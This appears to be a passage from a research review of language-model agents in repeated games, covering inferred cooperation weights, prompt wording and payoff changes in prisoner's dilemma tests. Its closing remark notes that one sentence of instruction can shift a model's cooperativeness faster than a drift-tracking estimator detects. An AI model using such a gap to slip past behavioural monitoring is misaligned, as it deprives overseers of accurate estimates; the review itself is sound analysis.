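Yao and colleagues worked backwards from each choice to the weight on the partner's payoff that would make it the best one. This weight is the same quantity as Damer and Gini's attitude. For this game it equals

(15 − 2*x* − *y*)/*y*

where *y* is the partner's last observed output. Both agents began at 5, which corresponds to a weight of 0. One then cut its output to 4, for a weight of 0.4, although its partner had offered nothing. It went on to 3.75, and its partner followed with 4 and then 3.75. By the fifth round both weights were 1.

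The gradual rise in the weights is partly a product of the formula, although the pattern looks much like matching a partner and adding something. The agent that moved first made two quick cuts to its output and then waited, producing 3.75 in each of rounds 3, 4 and 5. Its estimated weight still rose over those rounds, from 0.5 to 0.875 and then to 1, because its partner's output changed.

The researchers then made the partner raise its output to 5.625. The agent responded with 5, slightly more than the 4.7 that would have earned it the most. This reduced its own profit a little and its partner's by more. A weight of about −0.1 would explain this choice, but the reciprocation rule does not allow negative weights. Yao and colleagues instead assume a weight of 0 and add a separate dislike of unequal output. One choice is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

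When the partner cut its output to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. Yao and colleagues say the agent's weight returned to 1, but their formula gives 2 for these quantities, and would give 1 only if the agent expected its partner to return to 3.75 as well. Whichever weight is right, the agent resumed cooperation at once, whereas a reciprocating agent that had fallen to a low level would have needed several rounds.

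The prompt may account for much of this behaviour. For another game in the same study, the sample prompt included advice to signal cooperation with a low bid, match a partner that did the same and punish exploitation. If the agents in the production game were given similar advice, the experiment shows that Gemini Pro can carry out a reciprocal strategy, but not that it would choose one without that advice. When Yao and colleagues asked agents only to maximise their total profit over several rounds, the agents changed their output very slowly.

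### Famous games and the wording of prompts

Language models are trained on many texts about the prisoner's dilemma, including texts on which strategies won Axelrod's tournaments, so they may repeat a well-known strategy without working out whether it suits the game. Ufeoshi and colleagues named the game in their prompt. Jung and colleagues did not name it when testing responses to generous and extortionate partners, but they used the usual labels C and D for the actions. Pal and colleagues used neutral letters, as did Affonso, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used colours. Even with neutral labels, payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 make the game easy to recognise.

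Changing the payoffs is a stronger test. In one of Pal and colleagues' experiments, a player who cooperated gave the partner 10 points and lost between 0 and 10. GPT-5 cooperated less as this loss grew and came close to always defecting when it reached 10. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same strategy at every loss below 10. Its strategy also didn't change with the chance that the game would end after each round, even when that chance was one half. Unlike Claude Sonnet 4, people often change their response when the payoffs change.

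Small changes in the prompt's wording had large effects. When Pal and colleagues replaced "several rounds" with a stated chance of the game ending, Llama 3.3 70B stopped forgiving defections, whether that chance was 1 percent or 50 percent. The standard prompt already told the models that their reward was their total number of points, yet adding an instruction to maximise their own points made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defect almost all the time. All five models switched to defecting when told to exploit the other agent as much as possible.

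An agent that estimated a language model's cooperativeness would therefore be measuring the model together with its instructions. A user could change that cooperativeness with one sentence, and a particle filter designed for gradual drift would need several games to detect the change.
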